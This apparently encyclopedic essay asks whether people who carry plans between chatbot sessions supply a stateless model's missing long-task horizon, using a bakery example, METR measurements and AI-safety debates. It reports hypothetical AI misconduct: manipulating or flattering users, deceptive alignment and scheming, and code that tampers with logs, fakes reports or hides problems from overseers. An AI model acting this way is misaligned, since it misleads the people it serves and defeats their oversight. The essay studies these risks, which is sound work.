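# Humans as the memory and persistence layer for stateless AI systems

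## What a stateless model forgets and what its user keeps

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. By itself, a model is *stateless*, meaning that nothing in it changes when it finishes a reply. The next conversation starts from scratch unless something else supplies the history. People still use chatbots for projects that last months. They keep the plan, do the work, come back with the results and ask for the next step. Someone who does this might be giving the model an ability to act over long periods that it lacks on its own, or might just be using a tool. The difference matters for AI safety because people's comfort with today's systems rests partly on those systems' trouble with long projects.

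### Why the model keeps nothing

A language model's core is a very large set of numbers called its *weights*. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and further training shapes it into an assistant. The developer then freezes the weights. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the model does not learn any further while people use it.

To produce a reply, software first cuts the input into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

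$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes the behaviour of each call as a function of the fixed weights, the text of the prompt and the sampling procedure. The same question may get a different answer tomorrow, but only because the software drew different tokens.

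This seems to clash with experience, since a chatbot's fifth reply plainly takes account of the first message. The chat program does that. It is ordinary software between the user and the model, and it saves the transcript and resends it at every turn. Suppose the user writes $u_1$ and the model answers $r_1$. When the user writes $u_2$, the program sends $u_1$, $r_1$ and $u_2$ together, usually with some standing instructions $s$ from the developer in front. By turn $n$ the input has grown to

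$$s,\ u_1,\ r_1,\ u_2,\ r_2,\ \dots,\ u_{n-1},\ r_{n-1},\ u_n$$

If someone deletes the first exchange from the saved transcript, the model has no trace of it, and if someone inserts a reply that the model never gave, the model has no record of its own to check it against. Providers often cache parts of the computation to save money, but the model still depends on the text of the transcript.

The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. When the transcript outgrows it, the program has to drop or shorten part of the transcript. A *session* is one continuous conversation or run. When the user opens a new chat, the transcript is empty and the model has nothing from earlier sessions.

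### Three places where information can sit

Lin separates memory into parametric (stored in the model's weights), contextual (held in the current context) and external (stored outside the model).

A model's weights hold a lossy compression of its training data, which gives it the same general knowledge of bread, leases and tax forms for every user. The context holds the current conversation and any documents the user or the program has added. Logs, user profiles, files and search indexes can exist outside the model, and a product can insert selected material from them into the prompt. A developer may also train a later model on old logs, so a remark in a chat can in principle reach a successor's weights, but this is a slow and unreliable way to retain a detail such as a delivery date.

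According to Lin, some people wrongly think the model learns from their chats and gets to know them. Others hear "stateless" and wrongly conclude that the whole product remembers nothing, when the word only means that the weights stay fixed during use. To avoid both mistakes, Lin suggests asking where the product stores information and how it reuses it.

That is the right question, but Lin's list of outside storage covers only things that belong to the product. A paper notebook, a signed lease and the user's own memory are also outside the model, and their contents enter the context whenever the user types them in. *State* is whatever must be known about the past to choose the next step well. A *carrier* is the person, file or product feature that brings state from one session to the next. Within a session, the chat program carries the state. Between sessions, the user has to carry it if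 the product has no memory feature (a function that stores information from one session and supplies it in a later one).

### Time horizon and loss of control

A model's *time horizon*, the usual measure of how long a task it can manage, is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

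METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on a suite of tasks. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts counts as the length $t$. METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, in the logarithm of $t$:

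$$P(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

The curve crosses one half where $a = b \log t$, so the time horizon is $e^{a/b}$. The 50% success rate at that length is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

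The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The current figure is much higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. (On METR's previous set of tasks, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.)

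METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can run by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. Long tasks in METR's sense have a lot of state. Its typical example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

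ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same were true of the newest tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

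Work without a clear right answer is a bigger problem for applying the figure to ordinary life. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do, and expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. In its latest round, it also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies, both at a stricter 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are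 rough because they rely on a general capability index that may be a poor stand-in for METR's own measurements, but their direction is believable, since METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems pursue outcomes people did not choose and people can no longer correct them. A short horizon has looked reassuring because loss of control would presumably take a long series of steps that depend on one another, such as getting money or computing power and keeping people from noticing. A model that usually fails at tasks longer than a few days would probably fail at one of these steps.

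METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents its evaluation of GPT-5 as a step towards assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR promises better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to such a loss. But in METR's time-horizon tests, the model works with a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and manages the loop of actions and results, and no person carries out tasks for the model or returns days later with new information.

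### A bakery in ten sessions

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a good baker who has never run a business opens a small bakery over six months with the help of a chatbot that has no memory feature. She consults it in ten separate sessions.

| Session | Week | What she types in | What she does afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Her savings, her town and a request for a plan | Prints the plan and pins it to the wall |
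| 2 | 3 | The plan, with a request for a budget | Takes the budget to a bank and gets a loan |
| 3 | 6 | The budget and details of two shops to let | Rents the smaller shop, although the chatbot favoured the larger |
| 4 | 8 | The floor plan and the town's permit form | Files the application |
| 5 | 11 | Three quotes for ovens | Buys a used oven |
| 6 | 14 | The inspector's letter refusing the permit | Pays a plumber to add a sink |
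| 7 | 17 | Notes on four dense test loaves | Changes the flour and lets the dough rise for longer |
| 8 | 20 | Ingredient costs and prices at nearby shops | Sets her prices and ignores a suggestion to sell cakes |
| 9 | 23 | Opening hours and a request for a job advert and a rota | Hires one assistant |
| 10 | 25 | The opening date and a list of unfinished jobs | Opens the shop |

Her most visible role is *executor*, the person who carries out the steps. The chatbot only produces text, so someone has to sign the lease and get the oven through the door. She can also pass a step to someone else, as she does with the plumber.

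She also carries the state. At the start of session 6 the model has its weights and an empty context. If she types only that the inspector turned her down and asks what to do, she will get general advice about inspections. To get better advice, she has to supply the letter, the floor plan and the width of the oven she has already bought. She chooses what to include and may leave out something important. If her lease forbids deliveries before seven in the morning and she forgets to mention it in session 9, the chatbot may draw up an otherwise sensible rota around a flour delivery at five, which she can't use. She doesn't keep all of the state in her head. Some of it is on the wall, some is in the inspector's letter, and some is in the position of the oven, which she can look at and describe.

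She also controls the timing, because no session begins until she opens one. Between weeks 14 and 17 the chatbot does no computing about her bakery, and if the plumber fails to turn up, nothing on the chatbot's side will record it. She could have given up after session 3, or taken her notes to another company's chatbot for session 7 and continued the project much as before.

Finally, she filters and changes the advice. In session 3 the chatbot recommended the larger shop, but she took the smaller one, perhaps because it was on her street. Session 4 started from a floor plan of the smaller shop, and nothing in the context showed that the chatbot had recommended the larger one. Later advice builds on her choices as if they had been part of the plan from the start, and by week 25 the bakery doesn't match any plan the chatbot produced.

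These jobs don't all have to be done by the same person or thing. The plumber carries out a step but reports nothing back to the chatbot. The sheet on the wall records the plan but can't act on it. The assistant she hires in week 23 may follow the rota every morning without knowing that a chatbot drafted it. So a product could take over one of the jobs and leave her the rest.

Six months of full-time work is roughly a thousand hours, nearly 40 times the 27 hours METR measured. The comparison is loose, because METR's tasks are mostly software and the baker spent many of those hours baking and waiting for officials. But the baker and the chatbot, as a *person-model pair*, finished a project far longer than any on which METR has shown a model to be reliable by itself, and people disagree about whose achievement that is. Some would say the baker supplied the horizon the model lacked, so a short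 measured horizon is little evidence of what a model can bring about through people. Others answer that the horizon was always hers, because she set the goal, kept to it and could have dropped it in any week. And some think models are coming to need a person less for this role, because memory features can now carry state between sessions.

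## The view that people supply the missing horizon

People who think the baker supplied the horizon can cite how AI agents already work. The model inside an agent also keeps nothing between calls. Its scaffold saves each result, adds it to the model's input and calls the model again. The baker did much the same thing more slowly, using a sheet of paper on the wall.

Suppose a person types the text $h_k$ at the start of session $k$ and gets the advice $a_k$. She then does $b_k$, sees the result $o_k$ and puts together the text for the next session:

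$$a_k = M(h_k), \qquad b_k = E(a_k), \qquad h_{k+1} = C(h_k, a_k, b_k, o_k)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $E$ is the person as executor and $C$ is the person as carrier. If the baker follows the advice exactly and writes down everything that matters, the model receives the same text that a scaffold would have given it. Its replies then have the same probabilities, because a stateless model's replies depend only on that text. A perfect helper would therefore turn a chatbot into a slow agent. The baker wasn't a perfect helper, since she rented the smaller shop, so the equivalence is only partial for real people.

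A reader of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen's post for Redwood Research, asked whether people could themselves be a kind of long-term memory bank between prompts. The post is about AI systems whose long-term memory might spread bad values, and one defence Mallen suggests is to delete that memory from time to time. A person who remembers a deleted plan could type it back in.

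### Tools and oracles

People were arguing about whether a human in the middle makes AI safe well before there were useful chatbots. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would maximise some quantity $P$, given an existing data set $D$. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action.

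His example, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can and leaves the driving to him. A case from *Tools versus agents* shows the appeal of such a tool. Someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, the user can reject the first plan.

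In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined *oracle AI* in *Thinking inside the box*. An oracle is similar to a tool AI, but it only answers questions. They found that even a system this limited poses considerable control problems. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of an oracle whose answers might manipulate its users into asking easier questions.

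Karnofsky's definition assumes the data set $D$ is fixed before the calculation starts. The baker's data grew with every visit, and much of what she added (the lease, the used oven) came from acting on earlier advice or departing from it. If a tool's user carries out every recommendation and reports back, the two together repeatedly do what Karnofsky's agent does.

Nate Soares of MIRI has explained why a hard project is likely to end up in this form. He was commenting on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue that the blogger Raemon based on conversations with the researcher John Wentworth. A complete plan for a series of experiments would have to say what to do after every possible result, and the number of cases grows exponentially. Even if each of the baker's first nine sessions could turn out in only three ways, a plan written in week 1 would have to prepare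 for $3^9 = 19{,}683$ histories by session 10. Because she comes back, the chatbot only has to deal with the history that actually occurred.

Soares lists what might happen when someone asks an oracle for a plan of this kind. It might find no plan, or run out of memory and time. It might return a plan that involves running some other reasoning system as events unfold. Or it might ask for observations as they come in and return one local action at a time, as in the baker's case. Soares thinks the word "oracle" gives false comfort here, because people would still have to *align* the system that picks the actions, or get it to aim at what they want.

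### The argument in full

None of these writers sets out the whole case that people supply a stateless model's missing horizon, but it can be assembled from what they and others have written:

1. Separate sessions can add up to one long project if something carries the state from each to the next.
2. A person can carry the state and also carry out the steps.
3. Passing a plan through a person does not in itself make the plan safe.
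4. A plan that reliably reaches a hard and distant goal comes from a powerful search through possible courses of action, and the danger lies in that search.
5. A model that advises a person one step at a time is doing such a search.

If all five claims are true, a stateless model can be dangerous over months when people act for it and come back to it, no matter how short its measured horizon is.

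### How the past gets into the text

The claim that separate sessions can add up is hard to dispute, and it came up in a debate about how to prevent them from doing so. In September 2021, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the difficulty of AI alignment on Discord, with Soares moderating. Ngo imagined an agent that reasons well for days but loses coherence over weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting a system's "attention window" (roughly, its context window) was one way to reduce the danger, if developers raised the limit slowly and no further than the task required.

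He then explained that the limit would fail if anything the system attended to, or anything in its internal state, depended on past events in a way that leaked information about them. He said the tactic might still work some of the time, depending on how powerful the rest of the system was.

Ngo thought training alone could produce the limit if long attention spans didn't benefit the agent. Yudkowsky replied from memory that Transformer-XL, a model trained on a window of about 380 tokens, went on to work with about 4,000. A tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo, and Yudkowsky said a hundredfold one wouldn't surprise him either.

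The leak Yudkowsky described is how people normally use a chatbot. The inspector's letter exists because of an application the chatbot helped write, though nobody wrote the letter to give a model a memory. But the model has only the information about the past that the new text reveals, so sessions can form a project even as most of the reasoning behind earlier steps is lost.

The bakery shows that it is at least possible for a person to do the carrying and executing. Ngo went further, suggesting that people who fill in the gaps could help less general AI systems achieve much more, and compared this to animals evolving with a little help from humans. He meant it as a reason for hope, since people might then get valuable work out of systems that couldn't take over the world. But the same help would also let a system with harmful plans do more.

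### What a person in the middle changes

Ngo asked Yudkowsky to suppose that a system could make much better plans than any human but didn't carry them out. It would just write them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system selected the plans it showed them, and why it should matter that its output went through people on the way to having an effect. If a superintelligence designs a tiny machine and encodes it in DNA, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. (He asked readers not to present any one of his points as his main argument, because what he talked about depended on where the other person was stuck. This was his answer to Ngo's proposal.)

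In the case Yudkowsky chose, the person adds nothing because someone who retypes a DNA sequence usually can't tell what it will do. By contrast, the baker could look at two shops and judge for herself, and she could see that a flour delivery at five in the morning would break her lease. A person in the middle makes a plan safer only to the extent that they can recognise a bad step and are willing to refuse it.

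For a hard enough problem, people may not be able to extend an AI system's horizon very far. In Raemon's dialogue, a hopeful researcher intends to inspect an oracle's plans for curing cancer and reject the unfriendly ones. Raemon doubts that the researcher could always recognize them. Even a researcher who could might have to read an enormous number of plans before finding a good one.

Two commenters disagreed about how serious the second problem is. If a fraction $f$ of the plans is good, picking out a good one takes $\log_2(1/f)$ bits of information, which is about 7 bits if one plan in a hundred is good and about 33 if only one in ten billion is. The first commenter didn't see this as a fundamental difference, because developers could train another model to imitate the reviewer's judgments and sort the plans. The second answered that if a reviewer needed ten hours for each plan, there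 would be too few approved examples to learn from. At one in ten billion, the reviewer would take more than 11 million years, on average, to find the first good plan. The first replied that reviewers could rank plans or mark the bad parts, which gives a model more to learn from than a yes or no. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it surely differs between goals such as opening a bakery and curing cancer.

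So passing a plan through a person doesn't seem to be a safeguard in itself. Ngo looked instead for a safety difference in what the system is trying to do. He described a planner that receives a situation it isn't in and returns a plan that would work there. Such a planner has to reason about means and ends, but Ngo thought it different from an agent trying to achieve goals in its own situation.

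Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about hypothetical problems. He added that a plan whose output would harm the operators in the imagined situation might harm the real ones too. His other reply, which matters more for chatbots, was that if someone describes the real world to the planner as its hypothetical situation, the planner becomes the dangerous system without any change inside it. Soares pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was one, but said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command" (a typed instruction to a computer) away from the dangerous version.

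With a chatbot, the user can be that line. The baker described her own shop, asked the chatbot what to do next, and then did most of what it suggested. Any safety in planning for hypothetical situations is lost once users routinely describe their real ones.

Ngo also suggested that a plan has a cooperative part, which solves the problem for whoever carries it out, and an adversarial part, which manipulates that person. He didn't think anyone could separate the two cleanly, but he thought training might make the cooperative part much larger, for instance if the system could output only a short, high-level description of its plan. Perhaps the system would then spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people.

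Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also didn't expect an AI to divide its thinking the way Ngo had. Ngo later summarised him as believing that no training method could produce the 99-to-1 split. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he meant the methods people would come up with first, in the short time before someone else built a disastrous system. As for short descriptions, he joked that he could easily write a safe program that told Ngo to go and save the world. That program would be safe because the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan, and it wouldn't have to do any of that work.

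His answer about the 1% depends on how capable the system is. If a chatbot put 1% of its effort into flattering the baker so that she came back, she might get slightly worse advice about ovens, but nobody would die. Ngo's split could help a lot in a system that is only moderately good at planning, and Ngo said he had in mind the earliest systems able to plan and do research beyond human ability.

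### Is the danger in the search?

Yudkowsky sometimes asked people to picture a malfunctioning time machine instead of a mind. The machine outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. It has no feelings or motives, but some of its outputs would kill people, because killing certain people would in fact lead to more paperclips. He used the image to argue that a powerful search is dangerous however it works inside.

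Wentworth makes a similar point in Raemon's dialogue by asking the reader to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by likelihood of success. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Most of those plans acquire resources in ways that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and take far more information to specify than "get resources". This is true even though the list contains no agent and nobody has carried out any of the plans. Wentworth concludes that the hard part is choosing a plan, and this would be just as true if a person carried it out.

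In his notes on the Ngo and Yudkowsky dialogue, Soares applied the idea to a plan for founding a company. He argued that a plan that would succeed almost every time, whatever obstacles came up, would have to include ways of noticing and correcting whatever threw it off course. Such a plan would be just as alarming whoever or whatever wrote it. He also counted a loop in which an AI and a human keep revising the plan together as a plan in this sense, insofar as it works. This is about as close as the dialogue comes to the bakery case.

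Ngo questioned how much the argument proves. In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, he suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and leaving the rest unchanged. The argument clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, which programs already do without harming anyone. He thought it very likely failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and guessed that it failed for solving the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. Because the wording is the same in every case, the argument alone does not show where the danger begins.

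Yudkowsky and Soares didn't claim that the language models of 2021 were dangerous planners. Soares wrote that a detailed plan for saving the world from such a model would include some actions that were impossible and others that worked against each other. Yudkowsky saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that scaling it up wouldn't be enough for true general intelligence. Models have improved enormously since then, as METR's measurements show. Even so, using their argument to explain what a chatbot does with a baker goes beyond what they said.

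It also needs a goal that is hard to reach and a plan that reaches it reliably. Opening a bakery takes work, but it meets neither condition, because people did it for centuries without a superhuman search and many bakeries fail. The argument would be stronger if ordinary people with a chatbot regularly succeeded at projects where experts had failed.

### Choosing one step at a time

The last premise, that a model giving advice step by step is searching over the whole path, has the least support. Soares himself gives a reason to doubt it in his notes on the Ngo and Yudkowsky dialogue. He observes that replanning along the way is easier than planning everything in advance, because the planner only has to handle the problems that begin to appear. Since the baker kept returning, the chatbot didn't have to prepare for 19,683 histories, so it didn't need a search powerful enough to handle them.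 The more the person's visits explain how the project got so far, the less we can infer from its length about any search inside the model.

A model could come up with good advice in at least two ways. It might look for the whole sequence of steps that leads to the best final outcome and recommend the first one:

$$a_1^{*} \ \text{ from } \ (a_1^{*}, \dots, a_n^{*}) = \arg\max_{a_1, \dots, a_n} U(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

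Here $U$ scores the outcome at the end of the path. Or it might pick the step that best handles the problem in front of it:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} L(h, a)$$

where $L$ scores a step $a$ using only the present text $h$. In session 6, the inspector had refused the permit because the shop was one sink short. Either method would recommend another sink. The model doesn't have to think about opening day to give that advice, and the baker's success in week 25 doesn't show which method it used.

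The two methods lead to different choices when a step looks worse now but brings a better result later. Suppose the chatbot had recommended the larger shop, at a rent the baker could barely afford, because she would need room for a second oven in two years. That would be some evidence that it was considering later steps. A general preference for more floor space would be much weaker evidence, since any list of tips for new shopkeepers might include it.

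A defender of the last premise could answer that the search took place earlier, during training. Yudkowsky made a similar point about cats. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, many small parts of its brain change a little. Later those parts work together to catch mice, though none of them needs to run a search. Training could likewise have shaped $L$ to favour steps that lead towards some distant outcome. The model would then steer a long project without considering all of it in any one session.

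For that to happen, training would have had to adjust the model based on the outcomes of long projects, or a habit learned on short tasks would have had to carry over to long ones. Yudkowsky expects abilities to carry over in this way. He compares this to driving, where it would be hard to train an AI to drive red cars well but not blue ones. Ngo thought that AI systems could lack abilities that training had never rewarded, such as long-term memory. Neither presented measurements of advice given to people over months, so their exchange leaves the premise possible but unproven.

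Even a powerful search in every session might not add up to a single search over the whole project. Another commenter on Raemon's dialogue noticed that people who discuss oracles tend to treat the available information as changing over time but the objective as fixed. That fits a task like cleaning the kitchen for five minutes, but someone who sets out to find a new job may want something quite different by the end. The baker gave the chatbot her objective in her own words each session and was free to change it. If she had decided in week 20 to supply restaurants instead of opening to the public, session 8 would have started from the new goal. To keep pulling her towards some other outcome, the model would have had to pick that same outcome every session, from different text and with no record of having chosen it before.

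## The view that the horizon remains the person's own

On the opposite view, the six-month project was the baker's own, and she consulted the chatbot much as she might consult an accountant. An accountant could advise her well at ten appointments without having any plan to open a bakery.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the best case for this view in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), although they were writing about AI in general, not chatbots and their users. Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard, where Edelman was then a doctoral student. They expected AI to overtake people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubted that this would let AI take control of the world, because they thought its advantage would lie in work with short-term goals.

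### Advisors and chief executives

A short-term goal, in their sense, is one whose product people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before building it. Picking stocks to maximise next week's return is also a short-term goal. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, since nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

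Barak and Edelman then imagine two ways for a company to use AI. An AI advisor simulates the effects of decisions and may recommend one, explaining it by a measure its human boss understands. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive chooses the whole strategy. Its steps don't have to improve anything people can measure, and there may be no short explanation of why the strategy is good. In chess, the only justification for giving up a queen may be a huge tree of moves and countermoves. The company benefits only if it keeps following the strategy, so people have to trust the AI blindly.

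This contrast suggests that the baker is using a tool, and the horizon remains hers, as long as she can judge each step by its result, or by a reason she understands, before she commits to the next. If she has to keep following a strategy she can't evaluate, she has handed the horizon over, even though she still signs the lease and does all the typing.

| Suggestion | What she can check | When she will know |
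| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the flour | Whether the loaves rise | The next day |
| Add a sink | Whether the inspector grants the permit | Within weeks |
| Charge these prices | Takings against costs | A month or two after opening |
| Rent the larger shop, to fit a second oven later | Whether she needs the oven | In about two years |

Even the larger shop can pass, because she knows how many loaves one oven bakes and can estimate how many she might sell. It would fail if the chatbot could only tell her that she would understand the reason later.

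The person doesn't have to be able to think of the steps herself. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests next steps, and the person rewards each suggestion as it comes. The AI optimises only for that immediate reward and isn't powerful enough to seize control of it. If the person can recognise a good step, the AI's best strategy is to suggest good ones, and the person may reach a goal that was out of reach before. Carlsmith accepts that the AI is in some sense steering towards a distant result, but it does so only in the way that the person's checks reward. He suggests thinking of it as a succession of separate agents, each optimising over a very short time, which fits a stateless model well.

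Carlsmith points out that because this AI seeks only approval, a person it can fool will get plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for an AI takeover. This is some reassurance about loss of control, but a baker who has borrowed money can still be hurt by a plan that doesn't work.

Even if the baker checks each suggestion carefully, the chatbot can still influence where the project goes. If three different suggestions would satisfy her in each of nine sessions, then 19,683 sequences would pass her checks, and the chatbot's suggestions determine which one she follows. This hardly matters if they all lead to a reasonable bakery, but a series of individually sensible purchases could leave her with more debt than she would have agreed to at the start. To keep the horizon her own, she has to compare the whole project with what she wanted, as well as judge each step.

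### Why long plans may not pay

Barak and Edelman assumed for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI that plans over years, and asked whether it would beat people who had short-term AI to help them. They pictured a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. They argued that loss of control would require AI systems with long-term goals to be the only powerful ones in several key domains, since otherwise people could match them using safer systems.

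They doubted this mainly because the world is hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow until they swamp the forecast. If an initial error $\varepsilon_0$ grows exponentially at rate $\lambda$, a forecast is useful until the error reaches some size $\Delta$, which happens at time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

If errors double every week, a forecaster who measures the present a thousand times more accurately can forecast only about ten weeks further ahead. Errors in weather forecasts grow roughly this way, and beyond some horizon a complicated model does no better than a simple average. Barak and Edelman expected business and politics to behave in much the same way.

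Chaos also makes the baker's visits more valuable, because she brings new measurements each time. A planner who could see a little further ahead would have a small advantage over someone who looks again every few weeks.

Their other evidence was weaker. On Swedish army entrance tests of cognitive ability, doctors averaged 7.4 and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, so Barak and Edelman inferred that long-range decisions depend less on raw intelligence. But firms also choose executives for other qualities, which lowers their average score even if intelligence helps at every level. Executives of the smallest firms in the data averaged only 5.8, which is consistent with intelligence helping. Edelman, replying to comments on LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point. He said that good evidence about intelligence and long-term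 strategy was very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about their thesis.

The argument from chaos is better, but it has a gap. One commenter objected that it applies to systems that settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation, whereas money and technology can keep accumulating for a very long time. A planner can aim to be richer in ten years without predicting any particular month. Barak answered that simple rules would capture the predictable part of such a process about as well as complicated ones. That may be right for a bakery, but it's much less clear for a company developing a new technology, and neither had measurements to settle the question.

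### Short-term training and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman wrote that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". This claim rests on how developers train AI. Suppose a system gets a reward only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end. It reaches the reward with probability

$$(1-p)^H$$

With $p$ at 5%, the chance of completing every step is about 60% for 10 steps and 0.6% for 100. A system that almost never reaches the reward has little to learn from, so they expected developers to reward short pieces of work instead.

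A model trained that way has no reason to do badly on one piece of work for the sake of a later one. Their example was GPT-3. Once a text repeats "blah" ten or so times, the next "blah" is very easy to predict, so a model that maximized its total score over a long output might write a few, accept poor scores for them, and get nearly perfect scores from then on. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored it on one token at a time in text that people had written. The equivalent for the baker would be a chatbot that gave her bad advice in session 3 to get its way in session 10.

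"Cannot" is too strong, since they conceded in a footnote that training on short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals. They thought avoiding this would be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals. Developers may not want purely short-term systems anyway. As Carlsmith notes, a company that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

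What counts as short-term is also unclear when one reply covers a long period. The baker's first session took minutes and produced a plan for six months. In the comments, Edelman discussed an AI that tries to write the most profitable long-term plan it can. He called its goal long-term because long-term results determine whether it succeeds. He thought a version whose reward depends on the *predicted* results might be an interesting middle ground, though it still seemed closer to a long-term agent. A chatbot would be somewhere in this middle ground if its training rewarded plans that human raters expected to work.

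The most detailed objection to the essay came in a comment headed *Mechanism 1*. Suppose a company wants an AI to write good code. It can judge the code without running it, or run it and see, for example, what users report in the first hour. Running the code tends to be more informative, so companies will often feel pressure to do that. But then the training also rewards code that covers up problems, tampers with logs or fakes user reports. If the company discovers some of this weeks later and trains the AI to stop, the AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would later discover. In the second case, the company has created an AI with long-term goals when it only wanted a short piece of work.

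Selection alone could have the same effect. In the commenter's example, 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, while the other 95% tamper when they get a chance. If each round of checks caught 90% of the tamperers and none of the other systems, the share with long-term goals would rise to 34% after one round and 84% after two. The commenter's "wild" guess was a 40% chance of a significant tampering problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

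Edelman replied that companies would have to ignore the danger for this to happen. Even a superhuman AI would find it hard to hide every trace, and the damage that came to light would hurt the company. He compared using such an AI to employing a dishonest person or using shoddy accounting, which firms already spend money to avoid. Another commenter thought climate change and antibiotic overuse were better comparisons, because each firm would get rid of the visible symptom as cheaply as possible and society would bear most of the eventual harm. Edelman agreed that the argument would be convincing if the harm fell almost entirely on outsiders, but his gut feeling was that it wouldn't.

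The commenter who proposed *Mechanism 1* also raised *deceptive alignment*. A system that acquired a long-term goal during training would have a reason to score well, because poor scores would cause training to change the goal. Edelman found this plausible but speculative. He expected training to favour systems that aim for a good score, since they can learn how to get one from a huge number of examples, while a system with a hidden aim would have to reason its way to the same behaviour in each episode. He added that deceptive alignment would have to happen nearly every time to refute the essay, because otherwise people could use the systems without hidden aims. People would still need a way to identify those systems.

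### An agent without long-term memory

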